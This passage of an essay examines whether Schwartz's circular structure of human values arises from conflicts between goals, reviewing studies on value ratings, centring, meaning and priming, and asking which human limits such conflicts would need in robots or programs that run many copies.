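Psychologists call a circular pattern of correlations a circumplex, a term Louis Guttman introduced in 1954. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) explain in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* how to recognise one. When the variables are put in order and their correlations are written in a square table, the correlations first fall and then rise again with increasing distance from the diagonal.

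In Guttman's strict form, the circulant, all neighbours are the same distance apart, so the correlations are equal along each strip parallel to the diagonal of the correlation matrix. With six variables, for example, each might have correlations of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with the others, in order around the circle. In the looser form, the quasi-circumplex, distances between neighbours can differ. Schwartz's theory needs only the looser form. He told Steinmetz and colleagues that it is only about the order of the values, so they don't have to be equally far from the centre either.

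The boat's cosines meet the strict definition. The correlations between the program's ten tasks also meet it, but only trivially, because they are equal everywhere and therefore equal along every strip. A test that checks only for equal strips would accept them. The test also has to check for the fall and rise, because these make the pattern a circle.

Guttman's definition doesn't require variables on opposite sides of the circle to conflict. They can correlate negatively, positively or not at all. TIBCO's *Example 8*, a page from a statistics manual, describes his own data as correlations among six abilities in 710 Chicago schoolchildren. In *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, Acton and Revelle (2004) point out that the correlations in a circumplex can run from 0 to 1, particularly if all the variables share a general factor, as in research on cognitive abilities.

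If the boat gets a resource that is useful for every goal and g is one half, its cosines become 0.90, 0.65, 0.35, 0.10 and 0. The order around the circle is the same as before, but no pair has a negative cosine, so a circle can occur without any visible conflict. The program's tasks show that conflict can also occur without a circle, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Human ratings have produced several of these shapes. Steinmetz and colleagues collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, based on ratings by about 250,000 people. They grouped tables with similar patterns into eight clusters and tested the looser circumplex in each. Three clusters fitted well and had the values in nearly the order Schwartz predicts. In two others, the values formed two groups, with openness to change and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other.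 This looks much more like the thermostat than the boat. In another cluster, all ten values were in one half of the circle, and the lowest estimated correlation between opposing values was 0.62. They suspect a general factor, possibly a habit of giving high or low ratings to everything.

These results show that people's ratings don't automatically form a circle, even though every respondent has several goals and limited means. They don't refute Schwartz's theory, because differences between questionnaires and samples may explain some of them. For example, one of the two-group clusters came almost entirely from a single survey in Eastern Europe.

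### Two trade-offs and everything in between

The boat's goals form a circle because they meet two further conditions. The first is that two trade-off dimensions account for most of the relations between them. A trade-off dimension is a line along which moving towards some goals means moving away from others. The boat has one from north to south and one from east to west. All effect vectors have length 1, so if they lie in one plane, their ends lie on a circle. As you go round the circle from any goal, the angle between that goal and the others grows to at most 180° and then shrinks, so the cosines fall and then rise, as Guttman's definition requires.

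The second condition is that the goals mix the two dimensions in all proportions. If the only landing stages were due north, south, east and west, and several goals shared each one, the map would show just four clumps. Acton and Revelle call this pattern simple structure and contrast it with a circumplex, which needs variables that fall between any two axes at right angles. They add that a true circumplex has no preferred axes, so any rotation of the axes describes it equally well. The boat's goals could equally be described by northeast against southwest and northwest against southeast. The goals also have to surround the centre. If all the landing stages were on the northern shore, they would form an arc, and the goals at its western and eastern ends would conflict more than any other pair.

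How much of the relations between goals the two dimensions need to explain depends on the quality of the data. Suppose that only part of each goal's effect vector lies in the plane, and the rest depends on activities that affect no other goal. If the part in the plane makes up half of each vector's squared length, the two main dimensions contain 60 per cent of the variance among ten evenly spaced goals. If it makes up a tenth, they contain 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for ten unrelated goals. The circle would still appear in exact calculations, but it would be very hard to find in noisy questionnaire data.

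Limited means do nothing to ensure either condition. Suppose an agent has d independent kinds of action and its effect vectors are drawn at random, each with length 1. If the first axis points along one vector, the cosine between that vector and a second vector is the second vector's first entry. The squares of the second vector's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. Positive and negative entries are equally likely, so the cosines average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.71 with two kinds of action, 0.32 with ten and 0.10 with a hundred.

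*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the full distribution of the angles. In d dimensions, the probability density at an angle θ is proportional to sin θ raised to the power d−2. In two dimensions that power is zero, so every angle from 0° to 180° is equally likely. As the number of dimensions grows, the angles cluster more tightly around 90°. If an agent has many independent ways to act and its goals are chosen without regard to each other, most of its goals should therefore be nearly unrelated. The agent would still have to divide its effort among them, but pursuing one would hardly help or harm the others.

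Random goals form a rough circle if there are only two kinds of action, because their vectors all lie in a plane and can be ordered by direction. The goals are still unevenly spaced. With ten goals, the largest gap between neighbours is about 105° on average, and all ten fall in one half of the circle in about 2 per cent of cases.

Real goals aren't random. A designer may give a delivery robot goals that nearly all vary along two dimensions, speed against care and low cost against good service. If it also has goals in between, such as being fairly fast and fairly cheap, something like a circle is quite possible. For people, the two dimensions would come from Schwartz's two further principles, which concern whose interests a value serves and how it relates to anxiety. But those principles are claims about human motives and don't follow from compatibility and conflict.

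### Can compatibility flatten a sphere?

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, offer an argument that might fill this gap, because it appears to derive a circle from compatibility and conflict without assuming two dimensions. They first predict a sphere, because some values are incompatible and so belong at opposite positions in space. They then argue that the compatibilities turn the sphere into a disk, because values should lie closer together the more their mental representations overlap.

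The first step leaves the number of dimensions open, because opposition alone isn't evidence for one number over another. Five pairs of opposites can all lie along one line, as the thermostat's goals do when we map their cosines. They can also lie in a plane like the boat's, or each pair can have its own line, which takes five dimensions.

The second step fails for a different reason. Eight goals could have effect vectors that point from the centre of a cube to its corners. Each goal would then be compatible with its three neighbours (cosine 0.33), in mild conflict with three others (−0.33), and completely opposed to the goal at the far corner. These goals have plenty of compatibility and conflict, but their vectors spread equally across three dimensions, and nothing about their relations would reduce those to the two dimensions of a circle.

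Even if Schwartz's values form a closed chain of compatible values, in which each has just one neighbour on either side, they may not form a circle. The seam of a tennis ball is also a closed chain, but it winds around the ball instead of lying flat as a circle does.

For the chain to lie flat, the angles have to add up. If two neighbouring goals are 36° apart and the next pair is also 36° apart, the first and third goals must be 72° apart. On a sphere, this happens only if all three lie on the same great circle, like points on the equator. On the cube, neighbours are about 71° apart, but goals two steps apart are separated by only 109°, not 141°. The argument for a circle therefore has to assume that the compatibilities already have the sizes they would have on a circle, which is what it was supposed to explain.

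Borg and Bardi have good evidence that human values lie nearly flat. They used a method called unfolding, which places people and values in the same space so that each person is close to the values they rate highly. Its input is each person's ratings, reversed so that a high rating becomes a short distance. In a three-dimensional map made from the uncentred ratings of 69 university students in Britain, a plane accounted for 97.4 per cent of the variance among the ten values. Across the samples, the variance outside the plane averaged about 3.5 per cent and never exceeded 6 per cent. If the values were spread evenly over a sphere, a plane would account for only about 67 per cent of the variance, so they are clearly not spread that way.

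This supports the circle as a description of what people say is important to them, but it is weaker evidence about why the circle exists. The analysis started with three-dimensional maps, and the third dimension mainly reflected how highly each person rated values in general, so it couldn't reveal relations that need a fourth or fifth. Also, the overlap of mental representations falls under Schwartz's second explanation, similarity of motive, rather than the consequences of action. A boat or a rover may have no mental representations to compare, but its effect vectors still have angles, and anyone who knows what its actions do can check whether those angles add up.

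## Check whether human data show conflict in pursuit

Schwartz explains the value circle by what happens when people act on their values, but most of the evidence comes from people rating how important each value is to them. These ratings are evidence of conflict between actions only if people have adjusted their priorities in response to the conflicts they faced.

Bardi, Lee and colleagues describe in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* how this adjustment could happen. Suppose a manager asks an employee to do something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, and refusing does the opposite. Someone who cares a lot about both conformity and self-direction will feel torn every time this happens, and may seem inconsistent to coworkers. Bardi and colleagues expect such a person to care less about one of the two in the long run.

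On this account, ratings form a circle because actions conflict. Alternatively, people may simply give similar ratings to words with similar meanings, or the researchers' calculations may themselves produce the circle. All three explanations could be partly true, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they predict different results.

### The same order in 97 samples

For the 1994 survey, Schwartz used ratings from 25,863 people, most of them schoolteachers and university students, and drew a separate map for each of the 97 samples. Openness to change lay opposite conservation in 96 maps, and self-enhancement lay opposite self-transcendence in 94.

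He also checked the order of all ten values by counting the "moves", or swaps of two neighbouring values, needed to reach the ideal order. For example, if hedonism lies between stimulation and self-direction, one move puts it back between achievement and stimulation. Putting tradition back in its place behind conformity counts as half a move. The median sample needed 1.7 moves, and ten samples matched the ideal order. All but one sample needed fewer than 7 moves, and a random order would have less than a 5 per cent chance of needing so few. The match was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America.

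These figures are impressive, but they depend on where Schwartz drew the boundaries between values, and he drew them knowing what the theory predicted. All ten values had their own region in only 29 per cent of the samples. More often, eight had their own region and two were mixed together.

Structural equation modelling leaves less room for judgement. The researcher specifies in advance what pattern of correlations a circle implies, and a program calculates how far the data depart from it. Steinmetz and colleagues used this method in a meta-analysis, and only three of their eight clusters of studies fitted the circle well. So the two broad oppositions are very common in human ratings, but the full circle is less common than it appears from the maps.

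### What centring does to the ratings

Researchers often centre value ratings before analysing them, by subtracting each respondent's average from each of that person's ratings. Schwartz recommends this for most purposes because he thinks people's behaviour depends on how important a value is to them compared with their other values. Centring also removes differences in average rating between people who tick high numbers throughout and people who rarely do.

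Borg and Bardi compared raw and centred ratings in six samples. They used a measure called stress, which is 0 if the distances on a map match the data perfectly and rises as the match gets worse. They drew each map twice, once with the points free to go anywhere on a flat surface and once with them forced onto a perfect circle.

| Sample | Pairs of values with a positive correlation (raw) | Stress of free map, raw / centred | Stress of forced circle, raw / centred |
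|---|---|---|---|
| 327 British psychology students | 100% | 0.078 / 0.128 | 0.195 / 0.155 |
| 69 students in Britain | 89% | 0.074 / 0.086 | 0.165 / 0.106 |
| 2,261 British residents | 96% | 0.053 / 0.059 | 0.082 / 0.070 |
| 151 adults in the United States | 76% | 0.039 / 0.046 | 0.076 / 0.059 |
| 75 students in Iran | 89% | 0.096 / 0.139 | 0.229 / 0.153 |
| 54,673 adults in 29 European countries | 98% | 0.038 / 0.039 | 0.101 / 0.045 |

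Between 76 and 100 per cent of the pairs of values correlated positively in the raw ratings. Among the psychology students, even opposites such as power and universalism correlated positively. People who rate one value highly tend to rate the others highly too, so the raw ratings contain few signs of conflict.

Centring produces negative correlations whether or not the values conflict. After centring, each person's ten ratings have a fixed total, like the computing time that the program divided among ten tasks. If the ratings vary equally and are otherwise unrelated, every pair again has a correlation of −0.11.

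Centring can also make opposite values look completely incompatible when they are uncorrelated in the original ratings. Suppose that half the variance in each rating comes from a general tendency to rate everything highly, and the other half forms a perfect circle. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of 0.90 and opposite values have a correlation of 0. Centring removes the general tendency, which changes these correlations to 0.81 and −1.

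Whether centring corrects the data or distorts them depends on where the general tendency comes from. If it is only a habit of ticking high numbers, researchers should remove it. But Borg and Bardi think some people are guided by values more than others are. In the European sample, people with higher average ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (correlation 0.22). If an agent had a resource that helped all its goals, the general tendency would reflect real facilitation, and centring would hide it.

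This doesn't show that centring creates the circle. Centring lowered the stress of the forced circle in all six samples, but the free maps fitted slightly better with raw ratings, and the values in those maps were also arranged as Schwartz predicts. Centring also can't explain the order of the values, because it treats them all alike. If it were the only cause of the circle, power would be as likely to end up next to benevolence as next to achievement.

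### A circle from any data

Borg and Bardi also warn about how unfolding, the method that maps people and values together, turns high ratings into short distances. The researcher subtracts each rating from a constant. On a scale from 1 to 6, the natural choice is 6, which turns ratings of 6, 4 and 1 into distances of 0, 2 and 5. With a constant of 1,000, the same ratings become 994, 996 and 999.

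These last three distances are almost the same. To reproduce them, the map has to put every person at nearly the same distance from every value, which it can do by placing all the people in the middle and the values in a ring around them. The fit will look nearly perfect even if respondents answered at random. So this kind of ring isn't evidence of anything by itself, though a consistent order of values around it could be.

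This matters for the claim that the circle exists within individuals. Correlations compare people with one another, so they could form a circle even if no individual's priorities had that shape. An earlier study by Borg, Bardi and Schwartz examined this question using the first five samples in the table. If the circle describes individuals, someone whose point lies near benevolence should rate benevolence and universalism high, stimulation lower, and achievement and power lowest. In all five samples, the values formed a circle with the people scattered inside it.

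This is good evidence against the idea that the circle appears only when researchers compare people. It is much weaker evidence against the other rival explanations, because a person who gives similar ratings to words with similar meanings would also fit the map. The researchers had also centred the ratings, by subtracting each person's average, before subtracting them from the top of the scale. Someone who gives benevolence a 5 and has an average of 4 gets a centred rating of 1, which becomes a distance of 5 instead of 1. Everyone's distances then average 6, so no one is close to most of the values, which pushes the map somewhat towards the trivial ring.

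When Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with the raw ratings of the 69 students in Britain, no circle appeared in two dimensions. In their nearly flat three-dimensional map, the positions of the values closely matched those from the earlier study (correlation 0.96). The values therefore keep their order without centring, as long as the map has a third dimension. But the program uses all the respondents' ratings together to calculate one set of positions for the ten values, which is the same for everyone. The study shows that individuals fit this shared map, but it doesn't establish how each of them came to fit it.

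### Values that rise and fall together

If people adjust their priorities to conflicts, a person who comes to care more about one value should come to care less about its opposite. To test this, Bardi and colleagues measured the same people's values twice, calculated how much each person's score for each value had changed, and examined which changes went together. They also made two maps of the changes, one unrestricted and one in which the four broad groups of values had to lie in the regions the theory gives them. If the theory is right, this restriction should hardly raise the stress.

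| People | Time between surveys | Stress without / with restriction | Largest departure from the predicted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 pupils at schools in Germany and neighbouring countries | 9 months | 0.068 / 0.074 | Two pairs of neighbours swapped |
| 129 students at the University of Kent | 1 year | 0.17 / 0.19 | Achievement near the centre |
| 119 students at the University of Kent | 3 months | 0.15 / 0.23 | Stimulation near tradition and conformity |
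| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.09 / 0.12 | The social part of universalism near security |

The changes mostly followed the circle. Subtracting each person's first score from their second removes the effect of anything that stays constant, including their upbringing and any lasting habit of ticking high numbers. These results are therefore strong evidence against the view that the circle reflects only fixed differences between people.

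The four studies don't rule out similarity of meaning as an explanation for values changing together, since someone who comes to care more about being helpful will probably also rate being forgiving higher. Three of the studies also used centred scores, so a rise in one value had to come with a fall in at least one other. Bardi and colleagues reply that centring doesn't determine which values fall. That is a good defence of the order of values around the circle, but centring would produce negative correlations anyway. The Australian study avoided centring by asking people to choose the most and least important values from sets of six, but this also forced a trade-off.

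The circle also accounts for only part of the change. Two dimensions accounted for 33 to 36 per cent of the variance in the four studies, while about 22 per cent would be expected if the ten centred changes were otherwise unrelated. Chance raises that baseline in small samples, so the 36 per cent among the 811 pupils is the most convincing result.

The two Kent studies hint at the cause. If people adjust only after running into conflicts, the changes should fit the theory better after a year than after three months, whereas the delay shouldn't matter if similar meanings are responsible. The restriction did raise the stress less after a year, which fits the first explanation, but a difference between two groups of about 120 students could easily be chance.

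More importantly, none of the four studies recorded what participants did between the surveys. In the Australian study, people who had been through more major life events changed their values more (correlation 0.25). But a list of events such as bereavements doesn't show whether acting on one value had obstructed another.

### Does the circle come from the meaning of words?

Schwartz himself writes that a value's position on the map indicates its meaning. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, tested how much of the map meaning alone could explain. In seven studies with 1,086 participants in total, they asked people in Britain and Brazil to compare the values without considering how important each was to them.

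To compare the resulting maps with Schwartz's, Coelho and colleagues rotated, flipped and resized one map to fit the other as closely as possible. They then calculated a score that works like a correlation and equals 1 for a perfect match. When people rated the similarity of the ten values on a scale from 0 to 100, the score was 0.89 in Britain and 0.92 in Brazil. So people can produce something very like the value circle without ever saying what they want. This suggests that a language model could also pick up the circle from text alone.

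In another of the studies, 152 people dragged 57 specific values around a screen, placing similar ones close together, and also rated how important each value was to them. The map based on the arrangements and the map based on the ratings matched with a score of 0.74. About 59 per cent of the participants' arrangements resembled Schwartz's circle more than chance would predict.

The results depended on the task, however. When people sorted the 57 values into piles, the score was only 0.49. The values fell into two groups, with openness to change and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other. Steinmetz and colleagues found the same split in two of their clusters of importance ratings. Similarity of meaning can therefore account for some of the circle's failures as well as its successes.

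There are two reasons not to conclude that meaning explains everything. First, the researchers supplied some of the similarity. Participants who compared the ten values saw Schwartz's definitions, and those of benevolence and universalism both mention people's "welfare". Second, people may learn which values go together from what they do. Coelho and colleagues suggest that someone who earns money by saving lives as a doctor may come to think of wealth and helpfulness as similar. Conflict and compatibility in action would then affect the ratings by shaping what the values mean to people.

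Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values: Inter-value structure in memory*, tried to separate motives from meaning by timing people's answers. They showed students two values, one after the other, and asked how important each was. Students rated the second value faster if it was close to the first on the circle or opposite it than if the two were unrelated. In a later experiment, 48 students also rated how closely the two values in each pair were related in meaning. Position on the circle still predicted how fast they answered after the analysis controlled for those ratings.

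This counts against the simplest version of the meaning explanation. But the students rated relatedness on a four-point scale, which is too coarse to capture everything about meaning. Opposites can also be closely linked in memory because of their meanings, as "hot" and "cold" are. The timing therefore shows that the values are linked in memory, but not whether conflicts between actions created the links.

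The same experiment produced a less convenient result, which Pakizeh and colleagues mention only in a footnote. Distance on the circle correlated just 0.07 with the difference between a student's importance ratings of two values. Relatedness in meaning correlated −0.26 with that difference, so values closer in meaning tended to get more similar ratings. The importance scale had only four points, and the experiment used just 23 pairs of values. Even so, the maps use importance ratings, and these were more strongly linked to meaning than to distance on the circle.

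### Changing a value in a single session

Experiments can show whether a change in one value causes a change in another. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, by Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, first reports an experiment on 175 students at Cardiff University. The researchers excluded nine who had become suspicious. The students ranked 16 values, four from each of the broad groups on the circle. Those in the experimental conditions then saw an invented ranking, presented as the average for students at their university, in which one group of values, such as self-transcendence, took the top four places. The students read an explanation of what people with these priorities care about and wrote one of their own. Finally, they ranked 16 different values, again four from each group.

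When the invented ranking favoured self-transcendence, the new self-transcendence values rose by an average of 2.34 places from the first ranking. Self-enhancement values fell by 2.60 places, while openness to change fell by 0.13 and conservation rose by 0.38. The other three conditions followed the same pattern. The opposing group fell by 1.76 to 2.49 places, and the two remaining groups didn't differ reliably from a control condition.

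A ranking has a fixed number of places, so if one group rises, others have to fall. If this were the whole explanation, the other three groups would have fallen equally, by about 0.78 places each, when self-transcendence rose by 2.34. Instead, nearly all of the drop was in the opposing group. The students can't simply have copied the invented ranking either, because it placed the opposing and unrelated values about equally low. The experiment therefore rules out the method explanation for this result, and also the possibility that opposing values move apart only because something else, such as a change of job, affects both.

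This result doesn't rule out similarity of meaning. A student who has just written about caring for the welfare of all human beings may rank "authority" and "wealth" lower because they sound like the opposite. Conflict in pursuit is also an unlikely cause because the change happened within one session, which gave the students no chance to find out that seeking wealth interferes with social justice. At most, they were relying on conflicts they had met before.

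In three further experiments, Maio and colleagues measured what people did after priming, which brings an idea to mind without asking anyone to act on it. Words related to security made participants clean up more and show less curiosity, and words related to self-direction had the opposite effects. In the last experiment, words related to achievement made students more successful at a puzzle and less helpful to the experimenter, while words related to benevolence did the reverse. According to a summary by the Common Cause Foundation, a campaign group, 112 psychology students took part. The achievement group found more words in the puzzle than a control group did, and the benevolence group found fewer.

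These experiments measured behaviour, so they avoid the problems with ratings, centring and maps. If the effects are real, they are the best evidence here that values on opposite sides of the circle influence people's actions in opposite ways.

Still, this conflict need not arise in every agent with limited means. Neither finding words in a puzzle nor helping an experimenter gets in the way of the other. The effect apparently came from a change in the students' frame of mind. In Schwartz's terms, this is a psychological consequence, and an agent that can switch goals without carrying over a mood might not show it.

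Critics have also questioned how reliable priming effects are. In RSA's *In search of a prime example* (2013), Maio and the psychologist Tim Kasser replied that it makes little sense to doubt priming in general, because the brain organises knowledge in networks of associations and researchers have replicated a great many memory studies based on this. This defends effects on memory better than effects on helping an experimenter. It also makes the meaning explanation more plausible, since such networks would lead people to give related words similar ratings.

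So the human evidence gives good reason to believe that the two oppositions are more than a product of the calculations. The evidence that they come from conflict in pursuit is much weaker, because the rating studies didn't measure how actions affected people's goals, and the priming experiments didn't test whether pursuing one goal obstructed another.

### Measure the actions first

A better study would measure how people's actions affect each of their values and use the results to predict their ratings. It would need groups who understand the same words in the same way but whose actions have different effects. Coelho and colleagues mention one promising group, general practitioners, who presumably need to value both achievement and benevolence to succeed. A doctor who gets better at diagnosis advances her career and helps her patients. Researchers could compare doctors with salespeople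 on commission, who may earn more by selling customers things they don't need.

For a few weeks, the researchers would record what people in both groups did and what resulted, using working hours, earnings and reports from patients, customers and families. They shouldn't rely on people's own judgements of which values their actions served, because these would reflect the meanings of the value words as well as the effects of the actions. Someone may call visiting a sick friend benevolent simply because the visit fits the meaning of the word, even if the friend would rather have slept. Independent judges would then score how much each kind of action advanced or harmed each of the ten values. The scores for each value form its effect vector, and the angles between the vectors measure compatibility for all 45 pairs.

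The researchers would also need a measure of meaning, which they could get by asking a separate set of people from each occupation how similar the ten values are. Finally, the doctors and salespeople would rate how important each value is to them. For each pair of values in each group, the researchers could then fit a simple equation:

r = a + b·p + c·m

In this equation, r is the correlation between the two values' importance ratings, p is their compatibility in action, m is their similarity in meaning, and a is a constant that absorbs any tendency to rate everything highly. If conflict in pursuit shapes the ratings, b should be positive even with m in the equation. If only meaning matters, c should be positive and b should be close to zero. The 45 pairs aren't independent, since each value appears in nine of them, so the researchers could test whether b is larger than chance would produce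 by shuffling the value names in the compatibility table many times and recalculating b each time.

Comparing occupations tests this more directly. Suppose the cosine between achievement and benevolence is 0.3 for the doctors and −0.4 for the salespeople, while both groups judge the two words equally dissimilar. The pursuit explanation predicts that the two ratings correlate more highly among the doctors, while the meaning explanation predicts no difference between the groups.

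To check the method, the researchers could shuffle each value's ratings separately among the respondents. This keeps every number but destroys any real relation between the values. They would then centre and map the shuffled ratings exactly as they did the real ones. If the shuffled data produce an equally good circle with an equally stable order, the pattern comes from the calculations.

Medicine may also attract people who already care about both achievement and benevolence, so the researchers would have to survey people before training and again after several years of work. If the doctors' ratings of the two values were already linked at the start and the link didn't grow stronger, their work can't have created it.

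The judges should score direct harm separately from competition for time. If the ratings follow competition for time rather than direct harm, the opposition between achievement and benevolence depends on people's limited time, and we would have little reason to expect it in an agent that can pursue both at once.

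## Ask which human limits each conflict needs

Schwartz remarks that people pursue competing values through different acts, times and settings, but "not in a single act". This describes agents with one body. A person's different acts nearly always have to happen at different times, and much of the difficulty of holding competing values comes from having to postpone one to pursue another. An agent that can run many copies of itself can pursue both at once. One copy of a program can drive a hard bargain with a supplier while another helps a pensioner with a tax form.

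Copies end competition for time, so such an agent never has to serve two values in a single act. But the effects of one copy's act can still interfere with another's. If the supplier is the pensioner's daughter and the bargain puts her out of business, the hour spent on the tax form won't make up for it. Taken literally, the remark would remove nearly every conflict in the circle for such an agent, but that reading leaves out this interference.

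### Two tenants and one thermostat

A thermostat shows the difference. IAPCT (2022), an association for perceptual control theory, describes a thermostat as acting to keep a room at a set temperature despite disturbances such as the weather. The theory describes human behaviour the same way, as keeping perceived quantities at chosen levels.

Suppose a maintenance program has half an hour to adjust the thermostats in two offices, and each job takes half an hour. One copy can do only one of the jobs, but two copies can do both. If the requests instead concern the same office, and one tenant wants 18 °C while the other wants 24 °C, no number of copies can satisfy both because the room can have only one temperature at a time.

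William Powers, on whose work the theory rests, defined conflict in these terms in 1973. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes a passage in which two systems try to hold one quantity at different levels, so one can correct its error only if the other has an error. Powers thought the worst thing about such conflicts was that better control systems make them more violent. For example, suppose it is 21 degrees outside, a heater supplies k units of heat for every degree below 24, and a cooler removes k units for every degree above 18. The room settles at 21 degrees, where the heater adds 3k units and the cooler removes 3k. With ten such heaters and ten such coolers, the room is still at 21 degrees, but the machines use ten times as much electricity.

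Copies can therefore make a conflict over a shared condition worse. Pursuing the goals at different times or in different places still works. The tenants can agree on 18 degrees in the morning and 24 in the afternoon, or the landlord can put up a partition wall. But if the tenants take turns, the agent with many copies has to wait just as a person would.

### What the copies still share

An agent that escapes the shortage of hours by copying itself may still run short of compute, because every copy needs a processor and memory. Anjos and Reagans (2020) point out that time spent exploring new solutions leaves less time for using known ones, and the same is true of processor time when the budget is fixed. But such a shortage can't produce a circle, just as the budget that the program divided among ten tasks couldn't.

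Firms are already a little like agents with many bodies, because their employees can do different things in different places at the same time, but this doesn't help much if all the employees have to follow the same routines. Lavie, Kang and Rosenkopf (2011) argue that firms that explore and exploit at once may perform worse, because organisational obstacles can outweigh the benefits of balancing the two. They think separating the two by domain (field of activity) relieves a firm of some of these trade-offs but not all.

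Reputation may limit copies of a program more than it limits people. A landlord can be ruthless with his tenants and well liked in his choir, as long as the two groups never meet. But if one copy of a program breaks a promise, anyone who knows that the other copies run the same code has good reason to distrust them all. An agent with a thousand copies could therefore find it harder than a person does to seek power in one place and be known for fairness in another. Its operator could sell the copies under different names, but that would work only until someone discovered that they run the same code.

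### Anxiety, arousal and the group

An agent without anxiety would lack one of the reasons Schwartz gives for caring about security, conformity, tradition and power. In perceptual control theory, by contrast, distress results from conflict. Mansell and Huddy (2020), in *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, trace most long-lasting distress to unresolved conflicts. They describe someone with a phobia who wants to get closer to the feared thing to overcome the fear, but also to get further away to avoid harm or humiliation.

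If distress is only a result of conflict, an agent that felt no distress could have exactly the same conflicts. The phobia is a mixed case because the reason to approach is to overcome the fear, so an agent that felt no fear would have no conflict. A bomb disposal robot, by contrast, has to approach the bomb to do its job and stay away from it to stay intact, whether or not it feels anything.

Stimulation calls for high arousal, while feeling secure goes with calm, and one nervous system can't be in both states at once. One copy of an agent could be excited while another was calm, if they had anything like arousal, because each would have its own internal state. The priming effects that Maio and colleagues reported, if they are real, probably also depend on having a single internal state.

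An agent that depends on a group has more to lose by annoying people. An agent that could get everything it needed by itself would have much less reason to conform or keep up traditions. It could still come into conflict with its neighbours over land or electricity, and still care about their welfare as an end in itself.

The table lists the five limits and the oppositions that depend on each. The second column follows from Schwartz's descriptions of the values rather than from experiments.

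| Human limit | Value oppositions that depend on it | What would play the same part in another agent |
|---|---|---|
| One body acting in one place | Stimulation against security, because an adventure puts the whole person at risk. Achievement against benevolence, when both require being there | A machine that nobody can replace, or one object that all the copies have to use |
| Limited time and energy | Any two values, in no particular order | Compute, memory, electricity or money |
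| A single reputation | Power against universalism. Self-direction against conformity | A record of conduct that others hold against every copy |
| Anxiety and arousal | Self-direction and stimulation against security, conformity and tradition | A built-in penalty for risk or loss, or nothing at all |
| Dependence on a group | Self-direction against conformity and tradition. Power and achievement against universalism and benevolence | Dependence on operators, suppliers or other agents |

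Both main oppositions appear in several rows, so removing one limit would probably weaken an opposition without ending it.

### Two trade-offs that don't need a human

Someone who thinks the circle is general can accept all this and still argue that both oppositions have counterparts in almost any agent. Openness to change versus conservation would correspond to exploring versus protecting what one has, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence to pursuing one's own ends versus leaving room for the ends of others.

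Exploring conflicts with protection because an agent that doesn't know its world can often learn only by trying things, and some of them may do lasting damage. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves this for one class of agents. An asymptotically optimal agent is one that in the long run does as well as possible in whichever environment it is in. It can never stop trying things for good, because an action it has neglected might turn out to be better. The proof shows that, as a result, every conceivable event either eventually happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for being unable to bring about its own destruction.

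The theorem assumes that the agent can't count on near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that could would be able to stop exploring safely. The proof doesn't depend on fear, fatigue or group membership. An agent can avoid this result by exploring less, but it may then never find the best way to act. So even an agent with unlimited energy faces a trade-off between learning and staying safe.

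The conflict between one's own ends and those of others arises when agents act on the same things. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* discusses a passage in which Powers describes two people who reach opposite sides of a swinging door at the same moment. Each finds the door moving the wrong way and pushes back. Two robots could get stuck like this, and each would need some policy about when to yield. Schwartz's derivation of the values also supports this side of the argument, because two of his three requirements, coordinated interaction and the survival of groups, apply to a team of robots almost as well as to a village.

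This is a better argument for generality than limited means alone, because it identifies two particular trade-offs and explains why they are so common. A circle needs two trade-off dimensions, and uncertainty and the presence of others might provide them.

### Why these trade-offs may not produce a circle

The trade-offs between exploring and protecting, and between an agent's own ends and others' ends, may be present without being important. A translation program has goals of speed, accuracy, low cost and natural style. It works under uncertainty and for other people, but its main trade-offs are between speed and care and between literal and fluent translation. If the first two trade-offs make up only a small part of how its actions affect its goals, they won't determine the shape of a map of those goals.

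Protection also matters more to an agent that can lose more. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* mentions a chess-playing agent, which can't destroy itself however boldly it plays. An agent with copies also has less to lose when one is destroyed. If a robot has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down for good in each cave it explores, an agent with only one robot has a 12 per cent chance of getting it through 20 caves. An agent with 21 robots can send one into each of the 20 caves and keep one at home. It should expect to lose two, but it is certain to have at least one left unless something can disable them all at once, such as a flaw in the software they share. Exploring therefore hardly conflicts with this agent's survival.

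The trade-offs may also overlap. A delivery robot that tries a new short cut through a playground is exploring, but it is also pursuing its own ends at the children's expense. If most of its exploring is like this, the two trade-offs nearly coincide. Suppose c is the cosine of the angle between the direction of exploring and the direction of pursuing one's own ends, and the goals mix the two in all proportions. If the effect vectors can differ in length, the larger dimension contains (1 + c)/2 of the variance among the goals and the smaller one (1 − c)/2. When c is 0, the tips of the vectors lie on a circle. When c is 0.8, the shares are 90 and 10 per cent, and the circle becomes an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. When c is 1, the ellipse flattens into a line.

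The last objection is that an agent may care about protection and about others only as means to something else. A delivery robot that avoids collisions only so that it can make later deliveries has no reason to avoid a dent on its final round before being scrapped. A person who values security for its own sake doesn't become reckless on the last day of a job. Concerns that change with circumstances in this way don't give an agent the stable priorities that Schwartz's surveys measure.

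A defender can reply that human values started out as means too, since Schwartz derives all ten from what individuals and groups need to survive. That's a fair point about where values come from, but people came to treat many of these means as goals in their own right, and it is an open question whether another agent would. The case for generality is therefore strong for the two trade-offs but much weaker for a circle of values built on them.

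### An opposition that almost disappears in some countries

People in different countries have the same kinds of bodies and feelings but different resources and ways of life. If the value circle followed directly from being human, it should look much the same everywhere.

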